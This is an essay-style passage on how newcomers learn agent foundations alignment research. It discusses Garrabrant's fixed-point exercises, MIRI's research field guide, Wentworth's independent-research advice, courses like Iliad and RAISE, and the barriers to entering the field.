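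Other people doubted that explaining was separate from research. One pointed out that someone explaining a paper may find that it is wrong, which is original research. Another thought "distillation" was the wrong word, because researchers can often state the core of an idea in a few sentences. In this view, readers fail to follow because the steps between what they know and those sentences are missing, so they need dilution. This describes Demski's revision quite well, since he mostly added steps.

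Wentworth's post came at a time when several people were setting up contests and courses in distillation. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, from August 2022, describes a six-week programme in which groups of three or four people, each with a facilitator, did set readings and exercises. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that some of the resulting work was great but much of it was "kinda meh", and explained that people often write a distillation to learn a subject, before they are skilled enough to write a good one. Contests mostly produce distillations rather than the dedicated distillers Wentworth had asked for. Writing them is probably good practice, but a newcomer who searches for an introduction will find many weak ones.

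Readers needed this help most with the more mathematical theories that came after the sequence. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, from December 2022, is an illustrated introduction to a later theory of Garrabrant's and links to Wentworth's call. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Kosoy and a colleague who writes as Diffractor, is a theory of how to learn and choose when the true world is not among one's hypotheses, as in Emmy's case. Around the time of Wentworth's post, Kosoy, Diffractor and Demski were advertising a job that one reader took to be an adjunct distiller's role for that theory.

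Other readers applied the sequence to real AI systems, a connection Demski and Garrabrant had left for them to make. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems*, by a reader who found the sequence "thoroughly informative", uses it to explain why systems built on large language models are so hard to verify. The essay raises the worry that empirical safety research mostly reduces the failures people have already seen, without giving them a principled way to reason about the rest.

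## Practice with other people first: exercises, groups and mentors

In 2014, Soares wrote that "perhaps the shortest path" to a research post at MIRI was to study the books and papers in his guide, attend the nearest MIRIx workshop a few times, and then go to one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show an ability to contribute. He recommended the same path to people who wanted to work on these topics elsewhere. When he announced the guide on LessWrong, he invited anyone who planned to follow it to tell him, and offered them guidance and encouragement.

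The argument for practising with other people is partly that students who only read papers don't practise choosing a question, abandoning approaches that fail or finding a clear way to state an idea. The author of a finished paper has already done this work, but researchers have to do it themselves. Other people also notice mistakes that the student has missed and ask what vague sentences mean. On this view, students should attempt problems early, preferably with others, and turn to books when a problem requires them.

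Some readers of Soares's guide looked for study partners straight away. Two who were each a quarter of the way through a book on discrete mathematics agreed to keep in touch, and one suggested a short weekly conversation about their schedules and the harder exercises. MIRI couldn't offer regular contact to everyone. In the later version of the guide, Soares warned that there was often "quite a bit of time between workshops" and that places were limited, so newcomers needed something they could do without MIRI's staff.

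### Garrabrant's Fixed Point Exercises

Garrabrant built his exercises around fixed points because theorems about fixed points come from all over mathematics, so a student who understands all these theorems has learned the beginnings of many subjects. In *Fixed Point Discussion*, he divides pure mathematics into five branches and names a theorem from each: Lawvere's in algebra, Banach's in analysis, Brouwer's in topology, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in logic, and Sperner's lemma in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement.

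Fixed points also arise whenever an agent reasons about itself. An agent's beliefs about its own behaviour affect what it does, so they are accurate only if they lead to the behaviour they describe. Similarly, two players' strategies are in equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. Game theorists use Shizuo Kakutani's fixed point theorem to prove that such pairs exist.

Garrabrant divided the exercises into three sets, according to how one shows that a fixed point exists.

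| Set | Exercises | Method | Main theorems | Use in MIRI's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | 13 | Show that a fixed point must exist, without finding it | Brouwer, Kakutani | Reflective oracles, logical induction |
| Diagonal | 13 | Run a function on its own code | Gödel, Löb, Tarski on truth | Programs that cooperate through proofs, and the obstacle to self-trust |
| Iterative | 10 | Apply the function again and again | Banach, Knaster–Tarski | None that Garrabrant mentions |

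The first exercise needs no mathematics beyond counting. Garrabrant asks for a proof that, in a row of blue and green points with blue at the left end and green at the right, an odd number of neighbouring pairs have different colours. In the row blue, blue, green, blue, green, green, for example, the colour changes three times. The row starts with blue and each change switches the colour, so after an even number of changes the last point would be blue, but it is green.

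Two exercises later, the student proves that every continuous function (one whose graph has no jumps) from the numbers between 0 and 1 to the same range has a fixed point. Garrabrant's route uses the intermediate value theorem, but the coloured points can also be used to prove the result directly. For f(x) = 1 − x², a point x is coloured blue if f(x) is at least x, and green if f(x) is smaller.

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
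|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0 |
| Colour | Blue | Blue | Blue | Green | Green |

The colour changes between 0.5 and 0.75. With points a tenth apart, it changes between 0.6 and 0.7, and with points a hundredth apart, between 0.61 and 0.62. The fixed point is about 0.618.

The same argument works for any such function. The left end is always blue, because f(0) can't be less than 0. If f(1) is 1, then 1 is a fixed point and the proof is done. Otherwise f(1) is less than 1 and the right end is green. By the first exercise, some neighbouring pair then has different colours, however close together the points are. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which Garrabrant lets students assume, guarantees that some sequence of these pairs closes in on a single number x. Near x there are blue points, where f is at least as large as the input, and green points, where it is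 smaller. Since f has no jumps, f(x) must equal x.

Garrabrant also asks why the result fails when the interval excludes its endpoints. The function x/2 is a counterexample because its only fixed point is 0, which is one of those endpoints.

This proof shows that a fixed point exists, but repeatedly applying the function may not lead to it. Starting from 0.5, the function 1 − x² gives 0.75, 0.44, 0.81, 0.35 and 0.88, jumping back and forth across the fixed point, about 0.618, in larger steps each time. Starting from 0, the function 1 − x/2 gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, halving the distance to its fixed point, 2/3, at every step. The second function is a contraction, meaning that it always brings points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. In the iterative set, students prove Banach's theorem that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeatedly applying the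 function always leads to it.

In exercise 8 of the topological set, students look for a family of functions that changes smoothly while its fixed point does not. One reader's answer was to shift every number up or down by a small amount, stopping at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 1 for any upward shift and 0 for any downward shift, so it jumps between 0 and 1 as the shift changes direction. Garrabrant thinks that ideas built on fixed-point theorems have the same difficulty. For example, equilibria in games exist, but there can be several, they are hard to compute, and choosing one feels arbitrary.

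The diagonal set is closest to MIRI's work on logic. Students write a program that prints its own source code, then one that can do anything they like to that code, such as print it backwards. Next, they prove Löb's theorem from three facts about provability, which also explain why two programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Having proved the theorem, they don't have to take it on trust when it appears in Embedded Agency's five-and-ten problem.

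One exercise leads to an open question. Garrabrant asks students to show that no space X has points that can represent, in a continuous way, every continuous function from X to a circle. If such an X existed, every continuous function from the circle to itself would have a fixed point, but a rotation can move every point. This argument doesn't work for the numbers from 0 to 1, because every continuous function from that interval to itself has a fixed point, as exercise 3 shows. "Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory", one of the four research posts at the end of *Fixed Points*, asks whether a suitable X exists for the interval. If the points of X are agents and the numbers are their possible actions, the question is whether a set of agents could respond to one another in every possible continuous way. A student who has done the exercise can understand the question and why the rotation argument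 doesn't settle it.

Garrabrant suggested that MIRIx groups work through the exercises together, to give them mathematics to do instead of only papers to read. People studying alone could post questions and solutions on LessWrong, hidden to avoid spoiling the problems for others. He offered to thank anyone who found a mistake in a question. At least one reader found one, and he corrected it.

Readers who posted proofs in the comments could find out what was wrong with them, whereas a textbook would only have shown them a correct proof. One reader posted a proof of the intermediate value theorem and asked others to find holes in it. Someone replied that the proof referred to the function's slope, which a continuous function need not have, and a further comment gave a tidier proof based on the first. Another reader conceded "That breaks the proof" after a criticism of their sketched solution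 to exercise 5.

These are exercises in mathematics, though, and Garrabrant said they weren't directly connected to AI safety. One reader welcomed them but was "kinda skeptical" that they would help with alignment. Another, stuck on the general version of Sperner's lemma, didn't want to learn a lot of geometry that seemed far from the subject. Each exercise also has a known answer, and a student who can prove a stated theorem may still not know which questions are worth asking.

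### Running a small research group

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* gave groups advice on choosing questions as well as answering them. It compared alignment to moving a solid iron cube one metre wide, which weighs about 16,000 pounds. Lifting the cube would take about 150 people at 100 pounds each, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRI wanted more people to be able to work on the problem, and did not want to be the "bottleneck or authority" on how to think about it.

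The staff were answering people who asked how anyone could do research in one afternoon. They thought this seemed impossible only to people who planned to learn everything already known and then add to it. There is always more to read, and beginners can't tell in advance how much of it they need, so they may put off their own work forever. The staff recommended a method that a person or a group can use on the first day:

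1. Write a list of questions, including anything confusing. Anyone who has no questions should try to describe a solution to the entire problem until they get stuck.
2. Choose the most interesting question.
3. Write down everything that seems relevant, without worrying about whether it is true.
4. Turn these notes into claims that are definitely true or false, starting with the simplest case that is still confusing.

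The staff said MIRI had made much of its own progress in roughly this way. They accepted that people would sometimes need to read papers or study proofs, but thought the questions should determine when.

They suggested starting with one or two partners, because a larger group finds it hard to agree on a direction or a time to meet. Once the partners enjoy working together, they can invite three to six more people and elect a president with the authority to set the agenda. At a typical meeting, people put their questions on a public list and form small groups around the ones that interest them. After 45 minutes they come back together, report briefly, take a break and start again. Fewer than half of the meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, should be about existing material.

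The staff's most detailed advice was about conversation. They thought that at any moment one person, the transmitter, should be trying to explain something and another, the receiver, trying to understand it. The receiver should restate the idea in different words, take notes for the transmitter to correct, and look for at least two interpretations and ask which one is meant. While the idea is half-formed, the receiver should help find what is interesting in it, even if it has an obvious flaw, and criticize it only once it is clear. Everyone else should listen for misunderstandings and speak less than 10% of the words.

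The roles make it harder for students to accept an argument without understanding it. A student who can't restate the argument discovers the problem within a minute, while someone reading alone may not notice it for several chapters.

The staff also advised groups to ask more of members over time. A newcomer might read a particular paper or give a ten-minute talk at their third meeting, and help run a meeting by their fifth. The staff called their own ideas about groups "half-baked" and told readers to work out their own versions. One reviewer called the document the best guide they knew to discovering new ideas with other people. A full-time researcher who had no group, and no plans to start one, still found the transmitter and receiver roles useful. Both were giving opinions of the advice, which are weaker evidence than results from groups that followed it. At the time, MIRI named groups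 that were starting up or becoming more active in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver.

### Wentworth's advice for people without a group

By June 2022, MIRI was hiring less and had stopped running its workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, but thought it might resume them later. A notice at the top of Soares's guide recommended the field guide and a newer post by Wentworth, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. Wentworth, who expected to make about $90,000 that year, described how to become a self-employed researcher living on grants. He wrote for people who already had the technical skills, which he thought usually meant graduate-level education but not necessarily a doctorate.

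He argued that a field without agreed methods suits independent researchers because it needs people to find new ways of framing its problems. But researchers who share no common framework still have to explain their choices to one another at length, so he told newcomers to publish their ideas on LessWrong, with plenty of examples, and to ask experienced researchers directly for comments. He warned that these researchers ignore most posts that don't seem promising, but said they were much more likely to respond to a personal request.

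Public writing also helped newcomers get funding. Wentworth recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, and reported one manager's view that a successful applicant usually needs an application that shows a real understanding of the alignment problem, a reference from someone the managers trust, or published work that shows the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on published work. He left his job in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019, but guessed that someone with his background who already knew they wanted to enter the field could get one in a few months.

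Wentworth and the MIRI staff disagreed about how to choose a research question. He borrowed two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask chemists what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment were, or how their own work would help. The MIRI staff warned against trying to work out "top-down what the field as a whole needs", and told people to follow whatever interested them.

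The disagreement is partly about timing. One commenter, who had entered the field gradually while holding a full-time job, thought Wentworth's remark made sense for people seeking money to do full-time research, but that beginners obviously wouldn't have a good picture of the field yet. The MIRI staff's advice is easier for a beginner to follow because it requires only curiosity, but someone asking a fund for a year's pay should be able to explain why the work matters.

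A later reviewer found Wentworth's advice valuable but wanted to hear from someone who had started this way. Wentworth could speak from his own experience, but he had a broad technical education and had written on LessWrong about problems of agency before he quit his job.

### Courses and fellowships

Wentworth mentioned that some people enter the field through mentors instead. By 2025 and 2026 there were organised courses and fellowships for people who were strong in mathematics.

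| Programme | Length | Teaching | Selection | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theory course, 2025 trial | Six weeks, about four hours a week | Online lecture, discussion and problem set each week | Two entry problems | $200 fee, refunded for full attendance |
| Iliad Intensive, 2026 | Usually a month, full-time | In-person lectures, exercises and coding | Mainly mathematical ability | $5,000 towards travel and housing |
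| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | Three months | Individual research with a mentor | Mainly mathematical ability | $6,000 a month towards travel and housing |

Gergely and Kōshin's learning-theory course grew out of a set of problems that Gergely, a mathematician who had worked with Kosoy for two years, wrote for a 2024 summer workshop on AI safety. Afterwards, he and Kōshin decided to teach the material that people needed to solve the problems. The full course would be long, so they ran a trial in March and April 2025 on the early topics, including how many examples a learner needs. They expected the weekly problem set to take about two hours, as long as the lecture and discussion together. They gave it this much time because they had seen that people became able to use the material by solving problems.

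A standard result in this subject shows the kind of reasoning involved. Suppose a learner has 1,000 possible rules, one of which is always right, and wants a rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time. The learner keeps any rule that fits every example. A rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time has a less than 95% chance of fitting a single random example, so its chance of fitting 225 of them is less than 0.95^225, or about 1 in 100,000. There are at most 1,000 such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all 225 examples is below 1%. So 225 examples are enough to be 99% sure of getting a rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time.

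The argument assumes that one of the rules is always right. Emmy, the agent inside her world, can't meet this condition, which is called realizability. Gergely and Kōshin hoped that later courses would go as far as embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism. When applications for the trial closed, they reported "a very promising number of submissions", which is a sign of demand but not of how much the students learned.

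The Intensive is a broader course run by Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. Its topics include agent foundations, learning theory, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. About 20 people helped write the materials for the April 2026 group, and Iliad then published them. They include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions, so people who can't attend can still check their work.

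According to Iliad, students who do very well in the Intensive may go on to the fellowship, where each works on a research project with a mentor. In *Announcing*, Iliad scheduled the autumn 2026 fellowship for 7 September to 4 December in London, starting alongside an Intensive there, and planned to let fellows drop in on the lectures. Soares's shortest path also went from study to workshops to research, but Iliad pays people to follow this route.

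Iliad's organisers had the impression that students liked exercises, coding and a variety of activities each day. *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at Fields Academy in Toronto, includes the Intensive's curriculum among its suggested readings and has a week on agency and decision theory. The results reported so far don't show how many students become researchers, since the Intensive and its fellowship were both still new in 2026.

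### Too few mentors, and too much agreement

Group practice needs people who have time to teach. MIRI was so small in 2014 that Soares could offer personal guidance only while few people wanted it. Later programmes save teachers' time by choosing applicants who already know a lot of mathematics, so they do little to help beginners with the mathematics itself.

One proposed remedy is for successful newcomers to become mentors. *Some advice on independent research* recommends that researchers with their own agendas, of whom it considers Wentworth a good example, start mentoring sooner or later. Each new mentor would then have less time for research. Groups such as MIRIx avoid this problem because beginners can criticise one another's proofs without an expert, but they are less likely to notice that somebody tried the same idea years ago. Wentworth quotes another researcher, Adam Shimi, who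 observed that most people who try to go in a new direction choose the most obvious one, which everyone else has already tried. Wentworth therefore told newcomers to read enough to know which strategies had failed.

Mentors can pass on their assumptions along with their skills. This would do particular harm in a pre-paradigmatic field, because an apprentice may learn to see only the teacher's version of the problems. Wentworth thought the field needed people who weren't committed to its senior researchers' strategies. MIRI staff wrote in the field guide that they did not want "a hundred bright minds all asking the exact same questions".

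Their remedy was for people to start with their own questions. Wentworth's was to use knowledge that others in the field lack, as he had done with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. Both work best for people who arrive with some independence or an unusual education. A young student who has learned the subject entirely from one mentor has less to draw on.

Students who avoid mentors can still pick up assumptions from a reading list such as Soares's, and a student working alone has nobody to point out what the list leaves out. Publishing course materials at least lets outsiders challenge them. When Iliad released its course, a reader objected to how it stated the coherence argument, which says roughly that an agent must act as if maximising expected utility or be open to exploitation. The reader cited Kosoy, who had called that version of the argument a "weak man", meaning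 a poor version of a position that has better ones.

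## Whether reading alone was enough: what learners reported

In his research guide, Soares wrote that people who knew nobody at MIRI could still find a way in by solving an open problem on their own and sending in the result. Later advisers mostly told newcomers to find study partners, critics or a mentor as well. The evidence for choosing between these approaches is thin. It consists of a few learners' accounts of their own study, the history of one volunteer course, and complaints from people who had trouble getting in.

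### Soares's four months of study

By his own count, Soares spent slightly under 500 hours on seven textbooks between 11 August and 12 December 2013, about four hours a day, and finished five of them. He then went to a MIRI workshop and worked out a result with Fallenstein, with whom he later wrote the technical agenda. Less than a year after the workshop, he was recommending reading to others.

Soares's record is encouraging about how much reading is needed. If a university course takes about 150 hours, his 500 hours equal a little more than three courses, while Helm's list had 24. Soares later judged that two of his seven books were not very relevant, so a better list might have saved him some of that time. This experience probably influenced the guide, which has far fewer prerequisites than the list he had used.

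Soares's case is less encouraging about reading alone. He already had a degree in computer science, so he did not need many of Helm's subjects and was used to learning technical material. He was also in contact with MIRI before the workshop, and Muehlhauser had suggested at least one of the books to him. At the workshop he worked with Fallenstein, who already knew which problems were open and what people had tried.

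Soares learned the mathematics largely by himself but did his first research with others. His reading seems to have made him useful to them, but nobody can say whether he would have found a result at home with the same books and no invitation. The path he later recommended as the shortest, from books to a local group to MIRI's workshops, was close to his own.

### Turner and the readers of 2014

In 2018 Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, posted reviews on LessWrong as he read books from MIRI's reading list. They covered Halmos on set theory, Russell and Norvig on artificial intelligence, Axler on linear algebra and Wasserman on statistics. That year he also proposed limiting an AI system's side effects by penalising it for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own.

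Turner is good evidence that people can teach themselves from these books while doing something else. But he had the support of a university department and an adviser, and his research drew more on reinforcement learning theory than on logic. His case therefore doesn't show much about whether the guide leads readers to Löb's theorem and self-trust.

The readers who commented when Soares released the guide in 2014 mostly wrote before they had tried it, so their comments don't show how far anyone got. One who had been "a bit lost" in MIRI's papers was glad to have them in order, and Soares offered advice for the next attempt. Another thought the guide summarized MIRI's results so clearly that MIRI should post it on its site as a summary. One found it overwhelming, and two others arranged to study together. The comments do show that the guide met a need, and that several people looked for others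 to study with as soon as they saw how much there was to learn.

One exchange in the same thread better illustrates what a reader can get from a person but not from a list. Soares had written in the guide, without giving reasons, that many people expected the field might have to abandon von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. A reader asked, "Wait, what?" Soares replied with a list of objections to the theory. He thought one was valid and another plausible, and he thought little of the rest.

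The objection he thought valid concerns continuity, a rule that says roughly that a person will trade any good for any other if the odds are right. Suppose someone cares about both human lives and chocolate, but would not accept even a one-in-a-trillion extra risk to a life for any amount of chocolate. This person breaks the rule, and no single numerical score can represent their preferences.

The reader answered that such a person should forget about chocolate, because any effort spent thinking about it could go into slightly improving the odds for human lives. Once they have forgotten it, their remaining preferences obey the rule. The reader also doubted the plausible objection that a machine might have to break the theory's rules to accept correction. If people could get the machine's goals right by indirect means from the start, they would not need to tamper with it later.

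Soares put the probability that the theory would prove inadequate at about 15%. He would be readier to drop the first objection once he had sorted out his confusion about "Pascal's mugging", and the other once someone had a formal account of corrigibility. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for a small payment, and anyone who maximises expected value seems bound to pay, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise.

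A student with only the guide would have known that the theory was in doubt, but not why, how seriously Soares took the doubt, or what would change his mind. The reader who asked learned all this, which Soares had deliberately left out as a "can of worms". Any short guide has to leave such things out, and a newcomer will often not know which sentence to ask about.

### The readers nobody heard from

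People who gave up on the guide had little reason to write about it, so written accounts can greatly overstate how often readers succeeded. Suppose 100 people start the books and ten eventually contribute to the field. If six of those ten and three of the other 90 write about their experience, anyone who searches for accounts will find six successes and three failures, and may conclude that two in three readers succeed when only one in ten does. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many people started the guide, but any plausible numbers would also make success look more common than it was.

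Nobody compared readers who had mentors with readers who didn't, either. A simple comparison would mislead anyway, because mentored programmes select for mathematical ability, and their students would probably do better than other readers even if the mentors contributed nothing. A fair test would be to assign places by lottery among the applicants who only just qualify, then compare what the two groups had done two or three years later. Any programme with more good applicants than places could do this at little expense.

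Soares and Turner also studied before people could use language models as tutors. A student today can ask a model at any hour why a step in a proof holds, and might need a study group less for that. Soares's and Turner's records don't show whether this is true, or whether such a student would be any better at choosing a question.

One writer, giving advice on AI safety more generally, ranked ways to improve after an introductory course. In-person study with a mentor came first, followed by online study with a mentor, then in-person and online study without one. Studying alone came far behind all four. The writer was not very sure of the order, but this opinion is common and helps explain why several people tried to build something between a reading list and a mentor.

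### RAISE, a course for people without a teacher

The most ambitious attempt was Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE), the group that turned the basics in MIRI's guide into online lessons. According to *RAISE post-mortem*, its founder, Toon Alfrink, was a bachelor's student "coming out of nowhere" who knew perhaps 20 people in the Netherlands from the LessWrong community. In *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, he argued that the field had only about 100 researchers and that its main shortage was talent, so a course that made the subject easier to learn would be very valuable.

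In a discussion of these plans, someone designing lessons compared learning agent foundations to being handed a map of a mountain range and told, "Go get to the top of those mountains. Good luck." The lessons were supposed to guide students, letting them check their knowledge and always see where to go next. Others thought this would help people with jobs who had left university and couldn't take a course there. One person said the subject was "only a little over my head" and expected to pick up the background without much effort. A well-made set of lessons might have been enough to make the papers readable for someone like that.

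The lessons proved hard to use, and RAISE paused to improve them. It also produced eight lessons on inverse reinforcement learning (working out what an agent wants from what it does) and published the last on 22 April 2019. On 3 June, in *Our plan for 2019-2020*, it announced that it would turn to consulting on AI safety education. It shut down that month. On 17 July RAISE posted its whole map of prerequisites as one long article, which kept the material available.

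Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, wrote that the project had closed because its attempt at a study "didn't show any significant improvement". This seems to be the only attempt to measure learning in this part of the field. Leong doesn't mention how many students took part, and small studies often miss real effects. A trial with 20 students in each of two groups would fail to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation, which most teachers would be pleased with, about two times in three. RAISE's result is a reason to doubt that the lessons helped very much, but it is only weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

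Leong also asked why some people had doubted the project from the beginning. Oliver Habryka, who helped to run LessWrong, answered that nobody on the team seemed to have done alignment research or to have the technical background they were trying to teach. He thought this led them to teach what was obvious instead of what was useful, although he liked Alfrink and thought the project had promise. The person who criticised the consulting plan had a similar worry. They had advised the team to work out for itself what had to happen for AI to go well, and thought that RAISE had tried "far too early" to tell others what to learn and that consulting looked like a step in the wrong direction.

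Another answer in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE* distinguished mathematical knowledge, such as being able to state Pythagoras's theorem, from mathematical thinking, such as being able to prove it from first principles or to work out without a formula that one extreme value moves an average more than it moves a median. This person supported helping people get up to speed, but was less keen on new courses in basic mathematics, because such courses already existed and the knowledge they teach is "mostly" not useful for alignment. They thought it was more useful for MIRI's kind of work, but guessed that it was still not very useful.

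That is a fair objection to a course built on set theory and logic, and to MIRI's reading list too. In practice, though, learning to think is hard to separate from learning facts, since people usually learn to prove things by proving things about sets, numbers or programs. Working through the proof of Löb's theorem, for example, gives practice in thinking as well as teaching a fact.

Alfrink added his own conclusion to *RAISE post-mortem* in November 2021, when a Cambridge course called AGI Safety Fundamentals looked likely to succeed where RAISE had not. He decided that the difference was that the course's organisers used existing materials, so they could put all their effort into teaching. He had expected the difference to be more money, more time or more senior staff. He was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of doing the same.

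He may well be right that lessons take a lot of work to write, given how long Demski and Wentworth took to explain their own results. His comparison is less useful for agent foundations, because the Cambridge course covered AI safety in general, and good materials existed for much of that. The difficulty with MIRI's subject was that it often lacked them.

### Learning how to have ideas

RAISE tried to make known material easier to learn. Issa Rice, who kept a large public collection of notes on AI safety and learning, thought the problem came later, when newcomers had to come up with new ideas. In *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, Rice complained that the field had no explicit way to teach this. People gave newcomers books and posts, encouraged them to join discussions, and hoped they would learn to think well "by osmosis".

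Rice could find only three written attempts to do more. One was MIRI's field guide, another described a method of keeping notes on linked cards, and the third was about what makes people intellectually active. Rice credited all three to Demski and thought this was no coincidence, because Demski seemed to be the only person thinking about the question.

Rice also complained that newcomers had far too little support. Rice thought that somebody who stuck with agent foundations would probably produce useless work, perhaps partly because newcomers "can't distinguish crackpots from geniuses". The graduate student who could not tell whether MIRI had made up the vocabulary of its logical uncertainty paper had a similar difficulty until Soares answered a comment.

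Rice suggested a list of easy open problems. Programmers who run shared software projects often mark small repairs as suitable for newcomers, and doctoral advisers give first- and second-year students problems they can be expected to finish. Agent foundations had little of this kind. The technical agenda listed problems that its own writers had been unable to solve, and Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises had known answers. A beginner needed a problem that would take a few weeks and that nobody had bothered to solve.

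A reader of Embedded Agency suggested that a relevance logic might block the proof in the five-and-ten problem. A newcomer could test this by choosing one such logic and going through the proof line by line to look for the first step that fails. Whatever the result, the newcomer would learn something that wasn't in a book.

The list still has to come from someone who knows which problems are unsolved and can guess which are easy. Writing it takes an expert's time, as mentoring does, but many people can use a list that an expert writes once, so it would probably take less expert time than any other remedy proposed. On mentorship, Rice wrote, "I have no solutions here".

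Rice makes several more complaints in the titles of other notes, listed in *All pages*. One is "Distillation is not enough". Others are that newcomers in AI safety "are silent about their struggles", that it is difficult to get feedback on published work or find people to bounce ideas off, and that the field lacks a space for asking "stupid or ballsy questions".

The same index lists dozens of notes on flashcards, deliberate practice in mathematics and re-proving theorems after a delay, so Rice had clearly thought seriously about learning alone. That makes Rice's view that newcomers needed more support more persuasive than the same view from someone who had merely found the books hard.

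Rice's claim about distillation conflicts with Wentworth's view that the field most lacked better explanations, at least if Wentworth meant that they would be enough. The reception of Embedded Agency fits Rice's claim fairly well, since readers praised it for helping them understand MIRI's problems, not for helping them solve any. Similarly, a commenter in the discussion of RAISE thought the value of a graduate degree lies "more in training you to do research" than in teaching any particular background knowledge. A reading list can replace much of that teaching but little of the research training.

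Evidence from AI safety as a whole gives some support to the point about silence. *Documenting Journey Into AI Safety* describes many people as discouraged by their lack of progress and names access to mentors as a key bottleneck. It proposes that one learner keep a public record of the whole process, including criticism from mentors and peers, because much of what a mentor tells one beginner will be useful to others who have no mentor. The 2014 thread served this purpose by accident, and people can still read Soares's answer to the reader who asked about rational choice.

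*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel* reports a small survey of people in Australia and New Zealand, in which 17 respondents were working in AI safety and 20 hoped to. They rated lack of mentorship 3.03 on average as a hindrance, just behind the lack of well-paid local jobs at 3.11. Since 21 of them were doing or aiming at technical work of some kind and very few people anywhere do agent foundations, the survey supports Rice only in a general way, by suggesting that the shortage of mentors is not limited to MIRI's subject.

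### What it cost to try

People who studied for MIRI-style research also took a financial risk. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, written when MIRI had stopped its internships and its workshops for computer scientists, compares their position with that of people entering safety research based on machine learning (ML), the technology behind modern AI systems.

| | MIRI-style research | Safety research using machine learning |
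|---|---|---|
| Study materials | Few, and fewer new papers from MIRI | Good courses and textbooks for most prerequisites |
| University route | None | A master's degree, then a doctorate, often with a scholarship |
| Proof of quality | Votes on forum posts, which reward popularity | Papers that pass peer review |
| Work to do in the meantime | No ordinary job builds the skills | An industry job does |
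| If the attempt fails | Knowledge that few employers want | Skills that lead to well-paid work |
| Finding other people | Hard | Easy at conferences and local meetings |

According to the post, the most likely route in was to save enough money to live on for 3 to 12 months. Three months might be enough for someone who had already done much of the reading and made real progress in their spare time, but even they would need another month or two to get a grant. The writer suspected that this put people off, and that many of those who did try had waited until they could afford it.

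The writer was studying the subject because it suited their abilities, and was "largely undecided" on whether it was important. If anything, that makes the list of drawbacks more credible, since it doesn't depend on believing the world needs more such researchers.

One commenter had been to a conference session on AI safety with about 12 tables, each for a different topic. Nearly all were full, but the agent foundations table had only two people. The commenter knew several people who were interested in the field but found it hard to contribute, and had argued to people at MIRI for something like a doctoral apprenticeship, without arousing much interest. The commenter guessed that perhaps MIRI was not fond of academic habits, thought teaching would take too much time, or preferred to hire the few people who had already proved themselves.

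The same commenter pointed out that there might be mentors outside MIRI. Academics study Solomonoff induction, causality, decision theory and Chu spaces, which is their name for the mathematics of Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. A student could learn a great deal from any of these academics, although such a mentor may think that worrying about dangerous AI is silly. The commenter suggested inviting some of them to spend a sabbatical on the subject.

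One dissenting commenter had summarised, for an alignment newsletter, nearly everything substantial that MIRI had published in recent years, and believed they had understood MIRI's work better than most outsiders who had engaged with it. If so, careful reading can take a capable person a long way into the subject. It is less clear that reading would have made them a contributor, which they were not trying to become.

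### Whether the difficulty selects the right people

The strongest reply to these complaints came from a researcher who accepted most of them as "straightforwardly true" but thought they reflected the nature of the work rather than a fault in how people entered it. The researcher argued that nobody in a pre-paradigmatic field knows how to frame its problems, which skills to train or how to judge results, so nobody can write a standard course or set up a standard degree. Something that looked like a peer-reviewed paper would give false confidence, since most people doing MIRI-style research think that most of the others "are going about it all wrong". MIRI had run internships and workshops, but these had produced few new theorists.

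The researcher also argued that the obstacles were useful. A newcomer who has to find a path, choose a way of framing the problem and explain to sceptics why a result matters is already doing what researchers in the field do every day. A route into the field that removed these tasks would "not select for researchers well-suited" to the work.

Several people who doubted RAISE had reasoned the same way. One expected the most valuable contributions to come from people who ask questions nobody has thought to ask, which is hard to teach. They thought RAISE would at best produce people who could pass for MIRI researchers but be no more productive than MIRI's average, and MIRI needed exceptional researchers. Another reader was puzzled by this, since MIRI's typical researchers were already exceptional.

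The original poster replied that some of the obstacles have nothing to do with ability and instead select for people who have savings or happen to live near San Francisco. This seems right. An obstacle helps only if it stops unsuitable people more often than suitable ones. Suppose that 100 people want to enter the field, ten of them would be good at it, and half of those ten and half of the other 90 can afford six months without pay. Fifty people then try, and five of them are good. The proportion is still one in ten, but the field has lost half of its good researchers.

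Having to find one's own question is probably a fair test of a newcomer, because researchers can't avoid it, but having to work out the meaning of a term that a sentence could have explained mainly tests patience. Demski spent part of 2020 removing obstacles of the second kind from Embedded Agency, and nobody has suggested that this lowered the quality of the field's new researchers.

The evidence from MIRI's workshops is also weaker than it looks. They produced few theorists, though Soares got his start at one. The small number may mean that the skill can't be taught, or only that a short workshop is a poor way to teach it.

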